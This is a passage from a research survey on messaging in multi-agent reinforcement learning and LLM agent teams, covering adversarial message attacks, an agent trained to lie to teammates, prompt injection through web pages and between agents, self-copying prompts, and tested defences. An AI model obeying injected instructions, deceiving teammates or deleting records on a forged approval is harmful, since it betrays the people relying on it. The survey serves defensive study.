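The table gives success rates for seven of the tasks. MAPPO is a standard method that shares information only during training, and its agents send no messages. The middle column shows the better of the results from two earlier messaging methods, MAGIC and CommFormer.

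| Task | MAPPO, no messages | Better earlier messaging method | Message-free IWoL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight cars crossing an intersection | 97.7% | 96.3% | 97.1% |
| Two robots passing a narrow gate | 21.7% | 57.2% | 96.4% |
| Two robots herding nine sheep | 0% | 0% | 48.2% |
| Two robots using a seesaw to climb | 0% | 3.6% | 15.3% |
| Two hands opening a door | 57.5% | 85.0% | 95.0% |
| Two hands opening a bottle | 17.5% | 50.0% | 70.0% |
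| Two hands throwing and catching | 0% | 5.0% | 20.0% |

MAPPO and message-free IWoL both act without messages, so the large differences between them come from training. Lee and colleagues note that IWoL without its communication module and its reconstruction of the privileged state is MAPPO. When they removed either decoder, rewards fell drastically in the driving and four-legged robot tasks. Agents can therefore perform well without exchanging messages as they act, but these agents needed messages and privileged data during training.

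The comparison with earlier messaging methods is less clear. MAGIC and CommFormer also improved in most tasks when Lee and colleagues added the privileged-state decoder to them, so part of IWoL's lead comes from a better training signal.

In the fairer comparison, between the two IWoL variants, the message-free variant won seven to three. Pynadath and Tambe proved that free and honest messages can't make a team's best policy worse, so if the messaging variant scored lower, its training had not found the best policy. The result therefore shows how easily each variant learns, not how much useful information messages carry. Lee and colleagues likewise suspect that the message-free variant wins because of what it learns about the world. The count also includes small differences, such as the one at the intersection, where the messaging variant scored 660 points and the message-free variant 650.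 Each of those results varied by about 35 points across four training runs.

In some of the tasks, messages could also add little information. In the four-legged robot tasks, each robot's observation included its partner's exact position and orientation, and in the herding task it included the positions of all nine sheep. A real robot would have to estimate these with sensors or receive them by radio.

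The wheeled robots in the navigation task could not sense each other. Each observed only its own position and its destination. The message-free variant still did better than the earlier methods, but its robots followed routines they had learned together rather than observing each other. These routines may fail if a teammate behaves in a new way.

Lee and colleagues also reduced the number of other cars that each car could detect in a parking lot. The message-free variant's success rate was 63.7 per cent in the standard task and stayed near or above 50 per cent when the cars could detect no others, so much of its performance there also comes from learned habits.

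Lee and colleagues also compared IWoL with a method in which agents send messages through certain actions, which teammates observe and decode. That method succeeded in at most 35.6 per cent of parking-lot runs, compared with 63.7 per cent for message-free IWoL, and in at most 70.5 per cent of narrow-gate runs, compared with 96.4 per cent. However, its developers designed it for games in which everyone sees every signal perfectly, and Lee and colleagues adapted it to robots themselves.

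### Larger teams and corrupted messages

Messages seem to matter more as the team grows. With four cars at the intersection, the message-free variant succeeded in 99.5 per cent of cases and the messaging variant in 99.1 per cent. The messaging variant was slightly ahead with eight cars, and with 48 it led by 91.0 to 86.6 per cent. One would expect this if each car can sense only a limited number of others. But the evidence is weak, because with 32 cars the messaging variant led by 2.7 points, while each variant's results varied by more than 16 points between training runs.

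The earlier methods changed much more. When the number of cars rose from four to 48, MAPPO fell from 98.5 to 33.5 per cent and MAGIC from 99.5 to 75.0 per cent. The type of training therefore made a larger difference than whether the trained agents exchanged messages.

Lee and colleagues' case against messages in use rests partly on a smaller experiment, the toy junction that supplied a value for F in the break-even example. It uses the same grid as CommNet's junction. Reducing each number in a message from 32 bits to 8 or 2 lowered success by about 10 to 30 per cent. Replacing every message with random numbers caused the drop of about 60 per cent under attack.

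The cars in this version observe only their own route, so the experiment measures what happens when a team loses its messages and has no other information about its teammates. Cars that can see their neighbours can use those observations instead, as CommNet's cars did successfully in about 90 per cent of runs without messages.

Lee and colleagues' attack replaces every message at every step with random numbers, which is more than an insider in one car could do. They call this a worst case, but a trained attacker could do more damage with fewer messages. *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* (2025) tests its defence against random messages and also against an attacker that learns which messages reduce the victim's reward most.

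Lee and colleagues never attacked the message-free variant in their main experiments or appendices, though they describe it as attack-resistant. It is immune to false messages because it receives none. But it depends entirely on what each agent observes, and they did not test it with false sensor readings or misleading teammates. An attacker with access to the training system could perhaps also corrupt the messages there, causing the agents to learn to predict the wrong thing.

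### Small changes to a learned message

Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*, attacked learned messages in collaborative perception. The attacker could change each number in its own feature map by at most 0.1, so that the map still looked normal. The scores are average precision, from 0 to 100.

| Cars sharing data | No attacker | One of them attacks |
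|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.2 | 7.6 |
| 4 | 89.9 | 52.3 |
| 6 | 92.9 | 76.2 |

Random changes of the same size had no effect, so the damage came from how the attacker chose the changes. Honest senders weaken the attack, but six cars with one attacker still scored lower than two honest cars. When three of the six attacked, the score fell to 51.6 if they acted separately and to 35.1 if they coordinated their changes.

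The strongest version of this attack requires access to the victim's network. An attacker without access can train a substitute, but attacks designed on the substitute lowered the score for two cars only from 82.2 to 81.3. Two networks trained for the same job usually encode information differently, so a change that disrupts one has little effect on the other. An attacker who could also listen to real messages trained the substitute to imitate how those messages were encoded, and lowered the score to 72.5. A private learned code therefore gives some protection, but less if an attacker can eavesdrop.

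Tu and colleagues' best defence was adversarial training, which trains the receiving network on attacked messages. With four cars, one of them an attacker, this raised the score from 52.3 to 90.0, and it did not lower the score when there was no attacker. The protection was weaker against attacks missing from the training. Against three attackers, a network trained against one scored 75.3, while a network trained against three scored 88.5. All of these attacks stayed within the limit of 0.1, which need not apply to attackers who can replace a message completely.

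### An agent that learns to lie

In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) trained teams of six or 16 agents to cooperate through learned messages. They then replaced one agent with a self-interested attacker and trained it to maximise its own reward, while the others kept their policies. They gave the attacker no reward for harming the team.

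In two of the tasks, agents earned points by visiting squares that no agent had visited before. In the third, each agent had to reach its own goal without blocking others. To interpret the messages, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained another network to reconstruct an honest sender's observations from its messages. When they applied this network to the self-interested agent's messages, they found that the agent was reporting false information about which squares it had covered. This made its teammates' estimates of the covered area wrong. In the first task, the self-interested agent scored 103.7 points when it could send messages and 45.5 when it could not.

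These experiments measured M, O and F on the same tasks, which is rare. The scores are averages for the cooperative agents. The last row shows the result of the break-even formula for these scores.

| | Covering a whole map | Covering half of a map | Reaching goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest team with messages (M) | 67.1 | 52.9 | 29.1 |
| Honest team without messages (O) | 63.2 | 38.9 | 22.4 |
| Self-interested agent sends messages (F) | 45.6 | 34.8 | 8.9 |
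| Self-interested agent cannot send | 58.6 | 47.5 | 28.0 |
| Team retrained alongside the sender | 60.8 | 50.8 | 27.1 |
| Break-even attack rate | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.33 |

The attack rate here is the share of runs in which one team member is self-interested. When half of the map doesn't count, messages help so much that the team can tolerate a liar in about three out of four runs. When the whole map counts, messages add little, and the team can tolerate a liar in fewer than one in five runs. The scores without messages varied by 6 to 11 points between runs, so these limits are rough.

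The rates also treat all of the harm as coming from messages, but a self-interested agent takes points from the team through its movements too. Without a channel, it still cost the others 8.5, 5.4 and 1.1 points in the three tasks. If a team that never used messages would lose the same amounts, the formula becomes

q* = (M − O) / (M − F − loss through movement)

This gives 0.30 for the whole map and 0.35 for reaching goals. For half of the map the result exceeds 1, so the messaging team would stay slightly ahead even with a liar in every run. Blumenkamp and Prorok did not put a self-interested agent into a team trained without messages, so the assumption about that team's losses is untested.

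Retraining restored most of the team's score and left the self-interested agent with fewer points than its teammates. As in the cheap-talk model, receivers that have learned what a sender wants can discount its messages. However, the team learned to handle only one particular liar, and Blumenkamp and Prorok left the case where both sides keep learning to future work. They also found that lying gave no advantage on a map where the agents did not compete for the same squares.

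### Deciding by the consensus of many small groups

Adversarial training and retraining both prepare a team for attacks it has already encountered. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) proposes Ablated Message Ensemble, a defence designed to give a guarantee that holds whatever the false messages contain. It lets an agent tolerate false messages as long as they are fewer than half of those it receives.

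During training, the agent learns to act on a small random subset of its messages, such as two out of nine. After training, it works out which action it would choose for each possible subset of that size. It then takes the most common action if the actions are separate options, such as turning left or right, or the median if they are quantities, such as speeds.

The median removes the influence of extreme lies. If five honest robots report a target at 10 metres and an attacker reports it at 1,000, the average is 175 metres, but the median is still 10.

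The size of the subsets determines how many false messages the agent can withstand. If an agent receives n messages, c of them false, and uses subsets of k messages, the share of subsets without any false message is

(number of ways to choose k from n − c) / (number of ways to choose k from n)

When more than half of the subsets are clean, meaning they contain no false message, the median must lie within the range of actions computed from those clean subsets. Nine messages give 36 subsets of two. If two messages are false, 21 subsets are clean, or 58 per cent. If three are false, only 15 are clean and the guarantee fails. With subsets of three, the agent can tolerate only one false message. To tolerate four out of nine, the most that the limit allows, it has to consider the messages one at a time.

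Tolerating more liars therefore means combining less information in each decision. The vote between separate options is also vulnerable because subsets containing false messages can still decide it if the honest subsets disagree.

Sun and colleagues base the defence on the observation that honest messages usually overlap and suggest similar decisions. Where they don't overlap, the defence can discard the most valuable message. If only one robot can see an obstacle, the other robots' messages will outvote its warning as they would a false one. The defence therefore protects best when senders have much the same information, and losing any one message matters least. A Sybil attacker, who poses as many senders, could push the share of malicious messages past the defence's limit of one half unless the network controls identities.

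In experiments, agents using the defence earned significantly more reward than agents using the alternatives, including against attackers that adapted to the victim. Earlier defences, such as learned message filters, had no guarantee against such attackers.

### Attacks through behaviour alone

A team without messages still has to respond to what others do, and an attacker can exploit this. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this with pairs of simulated humanoid robots competing in simple games. They kept the victim's policy fixed and trained an opponent against it, using less than 3 per cent as many steps as they had used to train the victim.

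The opponent learned to win without playing well. In a game where it had to stop a runner from crossing a line, it dropped to the ground in a strange posture, and the runner fell over without being touched. When the researchers hid the opponent's position from the victim, the victim did much better, so it had been failing because of what it saw. Further training against this opponent protected the victim from it, but the researchers could train a new opponent that beat the retrained victim.

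These victims faced an open opponent, whereas teammates expect help from each other. Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied a single compromised teammate in battles from the video game StarCraft II. They trained a policy to find which of this agent's actions would hurt its team most, then made small changes to the agent's observations that caused it to choose those actions. The team's reward fell from 20 to 9.4 and its win rate from 98.9 per cent to zero.

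That defeat did not involve false messages, so removing the channel would not have prevented it. But the result doesn't measure deception alone, because a small combat team that loses one fighter's contribution may lose the battle even if nobody else is misled.

*Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (2024) presents a later defence, which trains each agent to estimate from its observations which teammates may be compromised and to adapt its actions accordingly. The estimate becomes reliable only after the agent has observed a teammate for a while, and a single bad action at a critical moment may do its damage before then.

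Sun and colleagues argue that attacks through messages are harder to notice than attacks that force an agent to misbehave. An agent forced to misbehave usually does its own job worse, which others can see. If the attacker changes only the messages, the sender behaves normally and the victim may not know whom to blame. Blumenkamp and Prorok's experiments fit this argument, since the self-interested agent did far more harm when it could send messages than through its movements alone. But that agent was pursuing its own reward, and one trained to do harm through its movements might have hurt the team much more.

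Imani and Lan (2026), in *AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy*, expect capable attackers to combine both methods. In their scenario, an enemy makes small changes to what each drone in a team observes and hears, timed for moments such as handing over a task. Each change would look plausible to the drone that receives it, but the drones' beliefs would gradually become incompatible. They argue this without experiments, and recent attack research such as *Finding the Weakest Link* (2026) still deals with messages.

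None of these studies compares attacks on messages and observation on the same task with equal effort. A fair test would train two attackers with the same budget, one to do as much harm as possible through messages to a team that uses them, and the other through behaviour to a team that only watches. The scores would supply M, F, O and G, the four values in the extended break-even formula. The two variants of IWoL would be good subjects because they differ mainly in whether messages reach the policy.

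## Experiments with language-model agents

Software that receives a car's radio message treats values such as speed and position as numbers, whereas a language-model agent usually receives text. The user's request, the developer's rules, the web pages the agent opens and the notes from its teammates all enter the model as one sequence of words. The model cannot reliably separate instructions from data in that sequence, so a false message can give the agent a new task as well as misinform it.

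Prompt injection exploits this weakness. An injection is direct if the attacker puts the false instruction in the user's request, and indirect if the instruction is in a web page, document or tool result that the agent reads while working. *Agentic AI Defense* (2026) notes that OWASP, a software security organisation, ranks prompt injection first among the risks to language-model applications.

### From a web page to a privileged agent

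Suppose a company runs two agents. The research agent reads web pages but can't change anything. The operations agent can delete customer records but never opens a web page, which seems to protect it. An attacker publishes a page that mixes ordinary facts with a false statement that a manager has approved the deletion of certain records. The research agent reads the page and repeats the false approval in its summary. The operations agent accepts the summary because it comes from the other agent, and deletes the records. Security researchers call the operations agent a confused deputy, meaning a program that misuses its authority because someone with less authority tricked it.

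In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) built a similar chain. A researcher agent gathered information, a validator agent reviewed the proposed action, and an executor carried it out on a database of 1,000 email records. The language-model agents ran on a 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4. Safin and colleagues planted a document containing a false approval and ran the chain on 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe.

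The validator never approved an unsafe task, but it treated the false approval as suspicious and blocked 59 per cent of the safe tasks. The attack therefore stopped much of the team's work even though it failed to take control.

In a second test, Safin and colleagues replaced the validator with a routine that forged approvals, simulating an attacker who had poisoned the agents' shared memory. With no further checks in place, every unsafe task reached the database. This result follows from the test's design. It shows what a compromised validator can cause, but not how easily an attacker could compromise one.

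### What messages add to a team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, team design and task. It used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and gave every design the same tools and prompts.

In the simplest team, agents work in parallel without contact, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. A centralised team has a coordinator that divides the task and checks the results. In a decentralised team, all the agents debate with each other. A hybrid team has a coordinator and also allows some direct exchange between agents.

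The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved. The whole numbers for separate agents are calculated from the relative changes Kim and colleagues report.

| Task | One agent | Separate agents, no messages | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 55 | 63.1 |
| Web research | 31.8 | 21 | 31.9 |
| Office work with 16 tools | 62.9 | 56 | 62.1 |
| Repairing software | 52.2 | 44.4 | 50.6 |
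| Command-line work | 34.4 | 35.0 | 27.8 |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8 | 17.0 | 28.2 |

The largest gain was in financial analysis, where the centralised team did 81 per cent better than one agent. Separate agents did 57 per cent better, so messages account for only about 8 of the centralised team's 28 percentage points of improvement. The rest came from working in parallel, which suits a task where one agent can read company filings while another reads the news.

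In Minecraft planning, by contrast, each step depends on the one before. A single agent looked up a recipe, placed the materials and finished. The centralised team gave the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, although only the crafting was necessary. All four team designs did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent. The teams that exchanged messages did better than the team whose agents worked separately, but only because messages recovered part of the performance lost by splitting the task.

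Across all six tasks, decentralised teams solved 47.7 per cent, one agent 46.6, centralised teams 46.3, hybrid teams 45.2 and separate agents 37.0. Messages therefore added about ten points when the work had to be divided among several agents, but teams that used them gained almost nothing over one agent that could do the whole job. The ten-point gain may be an overestimate, because nobody compared the separate agents' answers, and a vote or an automatic test might have picked out the good ones without any messages between the workers. The software and command-line scores are also rough, because each combination covered only 20 tasks.

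Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended not to help once a single agent solved more than about 45 per cent of a task set. This was their most robust statistical result, but it has exceptions. On office work, for example, a single agent scored 62.9 per cent and decentralised teams scored 66.4 per cent.

The teams also took 58 to 515 per cent more turns of reasoning than a single agent. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns, separate agents 11.4, decentralised teams 26.1, centralised teams 27.7 and hybrid teams 44.3. Per token (the unit of text that a model reads or writes), the centralised and decentralised teams achieved only about a third as many successes as a single agent, and the hybrid team a fifth. These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that all designs had equal budgets of reasoning tokens. Presumably that budget leaves out some of the tokens that teams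 use for coordination.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that single agents matched or beat teams on questions that require several steps of reasoning when both had the same token budget. The paper's explanation is that a message can't contain more information about the problem than its sender had, and a summary usually contains less.

### How errors spread

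Kim and colleagues estimate that separate agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralised teams by a factor of 4.4. These figures come from the tokens in the agents' execution records and measure the extra work caused by coordination failures. The share of failed tasks rose far less, to between 1.1 and 1.3 times that of a single agent. The amplification figure also did not predict performance on its own once the statistical model included other measures of coordination.

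In 16 to 25 per cent of cases, agents working alone failed to use information they had already established. A coordinator reduced this to 8.3 per cent. But messages introduced errors that separate agents can't make, such as misreading a teammate or disagreeing about who does what. These affected 1.8 per cent of cases in centralised teams and 12.4 per cent in hybrid teams, which had the most complicated communication rules.

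### Building on each other's discoveries

In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) found that messages helped more on problems where agents could build on each other's progress. Their agents had no assigned roles and communicated through a shared folder. Each agent claimed a different approach, wrote its findings and failures in a common log, and posted its scores.

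In one test, agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 played 25 unfamiliar puzzle games from the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, which gives no instructions. Teams of five completed 8.0 per cent of games, compared with 2.2 per cent for the best of five separate agents. The team used nearly twice as many tokens as five separate agents. Matching its result would have taken 33 separate agents, which would have used 4.9 times as many tokens as the team.

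All of the team's complete solutions came from four of the 25 games. In one of them, all 64 attempts by single agents failed, while 65 per cent of teams succeeded. Park and colleagues chose a model for which the games were hard because newer ones, such as GPT-6 Astra, solve them easily, so messages could improve their results very little.

A simple model explains how sharing saves time. Let X_ij be the time agent i needs for stage j of a problem. Separate agents finish when the fastest of them has completed every stage alone, whereas a team that shares its progress moves on as soon as any member completes a stage:

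T_separate = min over i of Σ_j X_ij

T_team = Σ_j min over i of X_ij

Suppose agent A needs one hour for the first stage and five for the second, while agent B needs four and two. Each would take six hours alone, but together they take three, because A solves the first stage and B the second. With only one stage, the two formulas are identical, so sharing saves nothing.

The model assumes that agents can tell when a stage is complete. The puzzle games provide this information whenever a player clears a level. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, often gives no reliable score until the end. Teams of two solved 60.7 per cent of its tasks, compared with 62.4 per cent when two agents worked separately and the official grader picked the better result. Coordination also uses resources, so teams need enough of them to benefit. In the puzzle games, agents working separately did better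 than teams until each agent had written about 400,000 tokens.

Messages let agents share ideas that scores don't convey. In a task about packing shapes into a small rectangle, one agent proposed placing each piece where it would touch the most occupied squares, but its own program was too slow. A second agent read the description, wrote a faster version without looking at the first agent's code, and later made the program's search more thorough. A third agent extended the rule to include the rectangle's walls. The team scored 0.945, while the best of 60 single runs scored 0.883.

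*Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search* (2026) found that agents free to choose what to report often left out failed experiments, even though these results would have helped the other agents abandon wrong hypotheses.

Kim et al. and Park et al. both compared agents that exchanged messages with agents that worked in isolation. The isolated agents could not watch each other work, so the results probably overstate what messages would add to a team whose members can see each other's actions.

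### Agents that want different things

The agents in these teams shared a goal. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) had pairs of GPT-4o agents with separate interests play four standard games in which each agent chooses whether to cooperate. The agents could exchange free text, exchange ten numbers with no agreed meaning, or send nothing. The researchers told each agent to be either cooperative or selfish.

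Free text had mixed effects. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where each agent does better by defecting whatever the other does, text increased cooperation between two selfish agents but reduced it between a selfish agent and a cooperative one. In both pairings, text produced more cooperation than any other condition by the last of ten rounds. It also increased cooperation in mixed pairs after ten rounds of the stag hunt, where cooperating pays only if both agents do it. In the harmony game, where cooperating is always best, repeated exchanges of text made selfish pairs cooperate less. Exchanging numbers seldom increased cooperation.

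In the fourth game, snowdrift, communication made no difference in a single round. The payoffs printed in the paper may explain this, because they make defection the better choice whatever the other agent does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. In a true snowdrift game, an agent does better by cooperating when the other defects.

Buscemi and colleagues report how often agents cooperated, but not how much they earned. In all four games, a pair earns the most in total when both cooperate, but a higher average rate of cooperation doesn't always mean higher earnings. In the stag hunt, two defectors earn four points in total, while a cooperator and a defector earn three. The experiment therefore shows that messages change behaviour when interests differ, but not whether they increase earnings.

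### Rewriting a message on its way

*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests an attacker who can read and alter the messages sent to one agent but can't change the agents themselves. The attacker uses another language model to write false messages tailored to the victim's role. The model generates each one from the genuine messages and its evaluation of how well the last attempt worked.

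The researchers attacked teams of GPT-4o agents built with two popular toolkits, AutoGen and Camel. In some attacks they tried to make the team produce a particular wrong answer or add a harmful function to a program, and in others they tried to make it refuse to help. Success rates ranged from 40.7 to 99.3 per cent, depending on the task, the aim and which agents could send messages to which others. The table shows some of the AutoGen results, as percentages.

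| Task and attacker's aim | Chain | Tree | All connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions, wrong answer | 93.1 | 40.7 | 43.9 |
| Biology questions, refusal | 96.3 | 93.7 | 94.9 |
| Programming, harmful function | 95.2 | 90.4 | 96.3 |
| Programming, refusal | 86.5 | 83.9 | 87.3 |

In a chain, each agent hears only from the one before it, so no other agent contradicts a false message. When several agents held a discussion, wrong biology answers, which honest agents could recognise as wrong, succeeded less than half as often. Discussion gave almost no protection against the harmful function added to a program, probably because the program still did its original job and the addition looked harmless.

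The victim's position also mattered. When all the agents were connected, altering the messages to the last speaker instead of the second raised the success rate for wrong biology answers from 43.9 to 95.3 per cent. More persuasive writing also raised the success rate, which in the tree went from 19.5 per cent with the least persuasive instructions to 40.7 per cent with the most persuasive.

He and colleagues also attacked two ready-made software-writing systems. In MetaGPT, whose agents work in a chain, the attack's success rate ranged from 75.7 to 100 per cent. In ChatDev, it was zero when the victim was the agent playing the chief executive or chief product officer, and 45 to 69 per cent when it was the chief technology officer or programmer. The researchers attribute the zeros to ChatDev's fixed goal and output for each phase of work. Agents in the coding phase handle code directly, so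 a fixed output constrains an attacker less there.

These attacks require control of the message channel. He et al. did not test authenticated messages, which would keep out most outsiders but not insiders.

### Prompts that copy themselves

An injected instruction can also tell the receiving agent to repeat the instruction in its own messages. Lee and Tiwari showed in 2024 that such prompts replicate across connected agents like a computer virus, as Paul and Nandy (2026) recount in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*.

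If a compromised agent writes to k teammates and each obeys with probability p, it compromises k × p of them on average. A self-copying attack grows at first if this number exceeds 1. Paul and Nandy measured a 31 per cent success rate for attacks through messages between agents. At that rate, an agent would compromise 0.93 others on average by writing to three and 1.24 by writing to four. The attacks they measured were not necessarily self-copying, so this calculation is only illustrative.

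The calculation shows that connecting every agent to every other involves a safety tradeoff. Honest agents get a chance to contradict a false answer, but a self-copying prompt can also reach more agents.

### Team layout and indirect injection

In *TAMAS*, Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025) assembled 300 attacks on teams of four specialised agents in finance, healthcare, law, education and news. They ran the attacks on ten models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B. Indirect injection succeeded in 27.4 per cent of cases on average when a central coordinator assigned the work, and in 56.4 per cent when the agents took turns in a fixed order. For GPT-4o, the rates were 8 and 50 per cent.

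Attacks could fail even when the agents didn't recognise them. With a coordinator, GPT-4o refused in only 2 per cent of indirect injection cases, and in another 90 per cent it neither refused nor completed the malicious action. Some models may also have failed at the attacker's task because they failed at most tasks. Mixtral completed only 30 per cent of harmless tasks with a coordinator, compared with 69 per cent when the agents took turns. GPT-4o completed more harmless tasks with a coordinator (79 per cent) than when the agents took turns (49 per cent), so its lower injection success rate is stronger evidence that a coordinator protects against these attacks.

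The coordinator did not protect against malicious instructions in the user's own request, which succeeded about 80 per cent of the time in both layouts. A coordinator that reads the request and plans every agent's work is also a single point of failure.

These attack experiments mostly used models from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models may resist the same attacks better, so the differences between layouts are more useful than the absolute rates.

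### Whether removing messages helps

Kavathekar and colleagues, He and colleagues, and Paul and Nandy all attacked teams whose agents exchange messages, so their results don't directly show what removing messages would achieve. Paul and Nandy tested 14 kinds of attack on a team of six agents that analyses financial documents. The seven kinds that entered through user requests or tool results succeeded 33 per cent of the time on average, slightly more often than attacks through messages between agents. Malicious instructions could still reach a team without messages by those two routes.

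Removing messages could stop an instruction from spreading between agents, but only if they share no other text, and most agents do share some. A coding agent that never receives a message still opens files its teammates have written. An instruction in a file's comments reaches the agent's model as the same words it would contain in a message, so for these agents, observing a teammate's text is nearly the same as receiving a message from it.

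A shared workspace can even be more dangerous than messaging, because a poisoned file can affect every agent that opens it, perhaps weeks later, while a message goes only to chosen recipients. The file may also have no reliable record of who wrote it, as in the scratch store that Abrahamsson and colleagues studied.

*Terrarium* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a test bed built around this kind of workspace. In one scenario, agents schedule meetings by posting their preferences on shared boards, and researchers choose which agents can use each board. Every agent has private data, but a single formula scores the whole schedule. Researchers can therefore measure how much an attack on the boards lowers the score, and they can also test for stolen data and blocked communication. They could use the same score with the boards switched off to measure O, the value of acting without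 messages, which the attack experiments lack.

Prompt injection is harder when agents observe only structured actions or numbers. Suppose a program reads a teammate's work and passes on just three fields: the task number, whether the work is finished, and whether the tests passed. An attacker can still lie by marking an unfinished task as finished, but can't use these fields to tell the receiver to delete a file. The protection depends on ordinary code that rejects anything except the allowed values. If an attacker can put a sentence in a field that a model reads directly, injection becomes possible again.

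*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) compares two designs. In one, agents select facts to send and a final model reads them. In the other, each agent reports a probability p and a fixed formula combines the probabilities, for example by adding their log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)).

In the second design, the most an attacker can do by falsifying a report is make the combined probability wrong. Suppose two honest agents each have independent evidence that a statement is true with probability 0.8, starting from even odds. Each reports odds of 4 to 1. Adding log-odds means multiplying odds, so the combined odds are 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. If an attacker replaces one report with a probability of 0.01, the combined probability falls to 0.04. If reports were limited to between 0.1 and 0.9, it would fall only to 0.31.

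Structured observation leaves out any information that doesn't fit in its fields. The agents in the packing task could have reported their scores as numbers, but the second agent received the idea of counting adjacent squares as a description in words. Structured observation suits agents that divide known tasks better than agents that search for new methods.

### Defences and what they stop

Paul and Nandy tested four defences, separately and together, on their six-agent team. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

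| Defence | User requests | Tool results | Messages between agents | Manipulated coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings in the agents' instructions only | 19 | 43 | 31 | 28 |
| Signed messages with recorded origin | 19 | 43 | 2.8 | 18 |
| Format checks and text filters | 8.4 | 9.5 | 31 | 22 |
| Separate privileges | 19 | 34 | 31 | 16 |
| Detection of unusual message traffic | 14 | 38 | 24 | 4.5 |
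| All four | 3.8 | 4.6 | 1.2 | 3.4 |

The full set of defences reportedly reduced overall injection success from 31.2 to 4.2 per cent and added 225 milliseconds to a workflow that normally took 4.8 seconds. The last row of the table averages about 3.2 per cent when every kind of attack is weighted equally, so the 4.2 per cent figure is not fully explained.

Paul and Nandy tested one system of six agents, using a fixed set of 50 texts for each of the 14 kinds of attack. They ran the attacks on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B and reported the highest success rate among the three. They warn that an attacker who adapts to the defences could succeed more often, and cite a review in which adaptive attacks on leading defences succeeded more than 85 per cent of the time.

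The average attack success rate that Paul and Nandy report for signed messages, 2.8 per cent, also looks too low. They explain how signing prevents three of the four kinds of message attack. The fourth floods the receiver with text until its original instructions no longer fit in the model's context window, and it succeeded 28 per cent of the time without signing. If signing had no effect on that attack, the average across the four kinds would be at least 7 per cent.

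Safin and colleagues tested signatures against a stronger attacker. Their executor required a signed token for each task and also checked the action against a separate list of permitted actions. When the attacker held the signing key, the token alone let every unsafe action through, while the list alone stopped them all. This comparison used a single run of 60 tasks, but the weakness is general because a signature can identify the sender without showing that the action is allowed. For example, an agent that has absorbed an injected instruction can still sign its next message correctly.

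Recording where information came from can therefore help more than a signature alone. *Agentic AI Defense* describes systems that label everything a tool returns as untrusted and forbid untrusted text from triggering sensitive actions, whatever the text contains. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (2026) describes a design in which each new instruction carries a signed record of the instruction it came from and inherits that instruction's restrictions. If the original request forbids access to passwords, every instruction derived from it does too, even if a model has been persuaded that access is necessary.

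*PCM* (2026) combines this approach with a fixed message format. Ordinary code checks each part of a message before it reaches the model, discards the parts that fail, and marks the rest as proven or only claimed by the sender. An attacker may still take over one agent, but the design limits what that agent can make the others believe or do.

Text filters protect more routes, but they have to recognise an attack by its content. Paul and Nandy's filters reduced injection through tool results from 43 to 9.5 per cent and blocked 2.3 per cent of harmless text. They left attacks between agents at 31 per cent, even though every internal message passed through them.

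Safin and colleagues instead used a filter to keep safe tasks from being wrongly blocked. An additional model removed false claims of approval before the validator read them, and the share of safe tasks blocked fell from 49 to 7 per cent. The validator then approved 4 per cent of the unsafe tasks, up from none, but the executor's separate checks, which used fixed permissions, stopped those actions.

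In Paul and Nandy's tests, separate privileges did little to stop agents from accepting false instructions, but they blocked every observed attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role because the agent had no access to it. An attacker can still misuse whatever access the role allows, so the operations agent in the earlier example would remain dangerous if its job included deleting records.

How good the defences need to be depends on how much harm a successful attack does. In financial analysis, Kim and colleagues' centralised teams solved 63.1 per cent of tasks and separate agents about 54.8 per cent, so messages added 0.083 of a completed task per task attempted. Suppose that attacks on messages succeed 31 per cent of the time, as in Paul and Nandy's undefended team, and that each success cancels the value of ten completed tasks. The average loss per attacked task is then 3.1 completed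 tasks, and losses cancel the gain from messages when about 2.7 per cent of tasks are attacked (0.083 / 3.1). With all four defences, attacks on messages succeed 1.2 per cent of the time, and this break-even rate rises to 69 per cent. If each success cancels the value of 100 tasks instead of ten, the two break-even rates fall to 0.27 and 6.9 per cent. The calculation mixes two different systems and ignores the cost of extra tokens, but it shows why messages can be worth reading for an agent that can only write summaries but not for one that can delete records.

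## Collusion with and without a channel

Agents can also use messages to collude against someone else, as when two sellers agree to fix a price. This is explicit collusion. In tacit collusion, agents reach a similar outcome just by reacting to each other's visible conduct. Most of the research concerns markets, where economists can calculate what competing sellers would charge and measure how far actual prices exceed it.

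### How high prices last without messages

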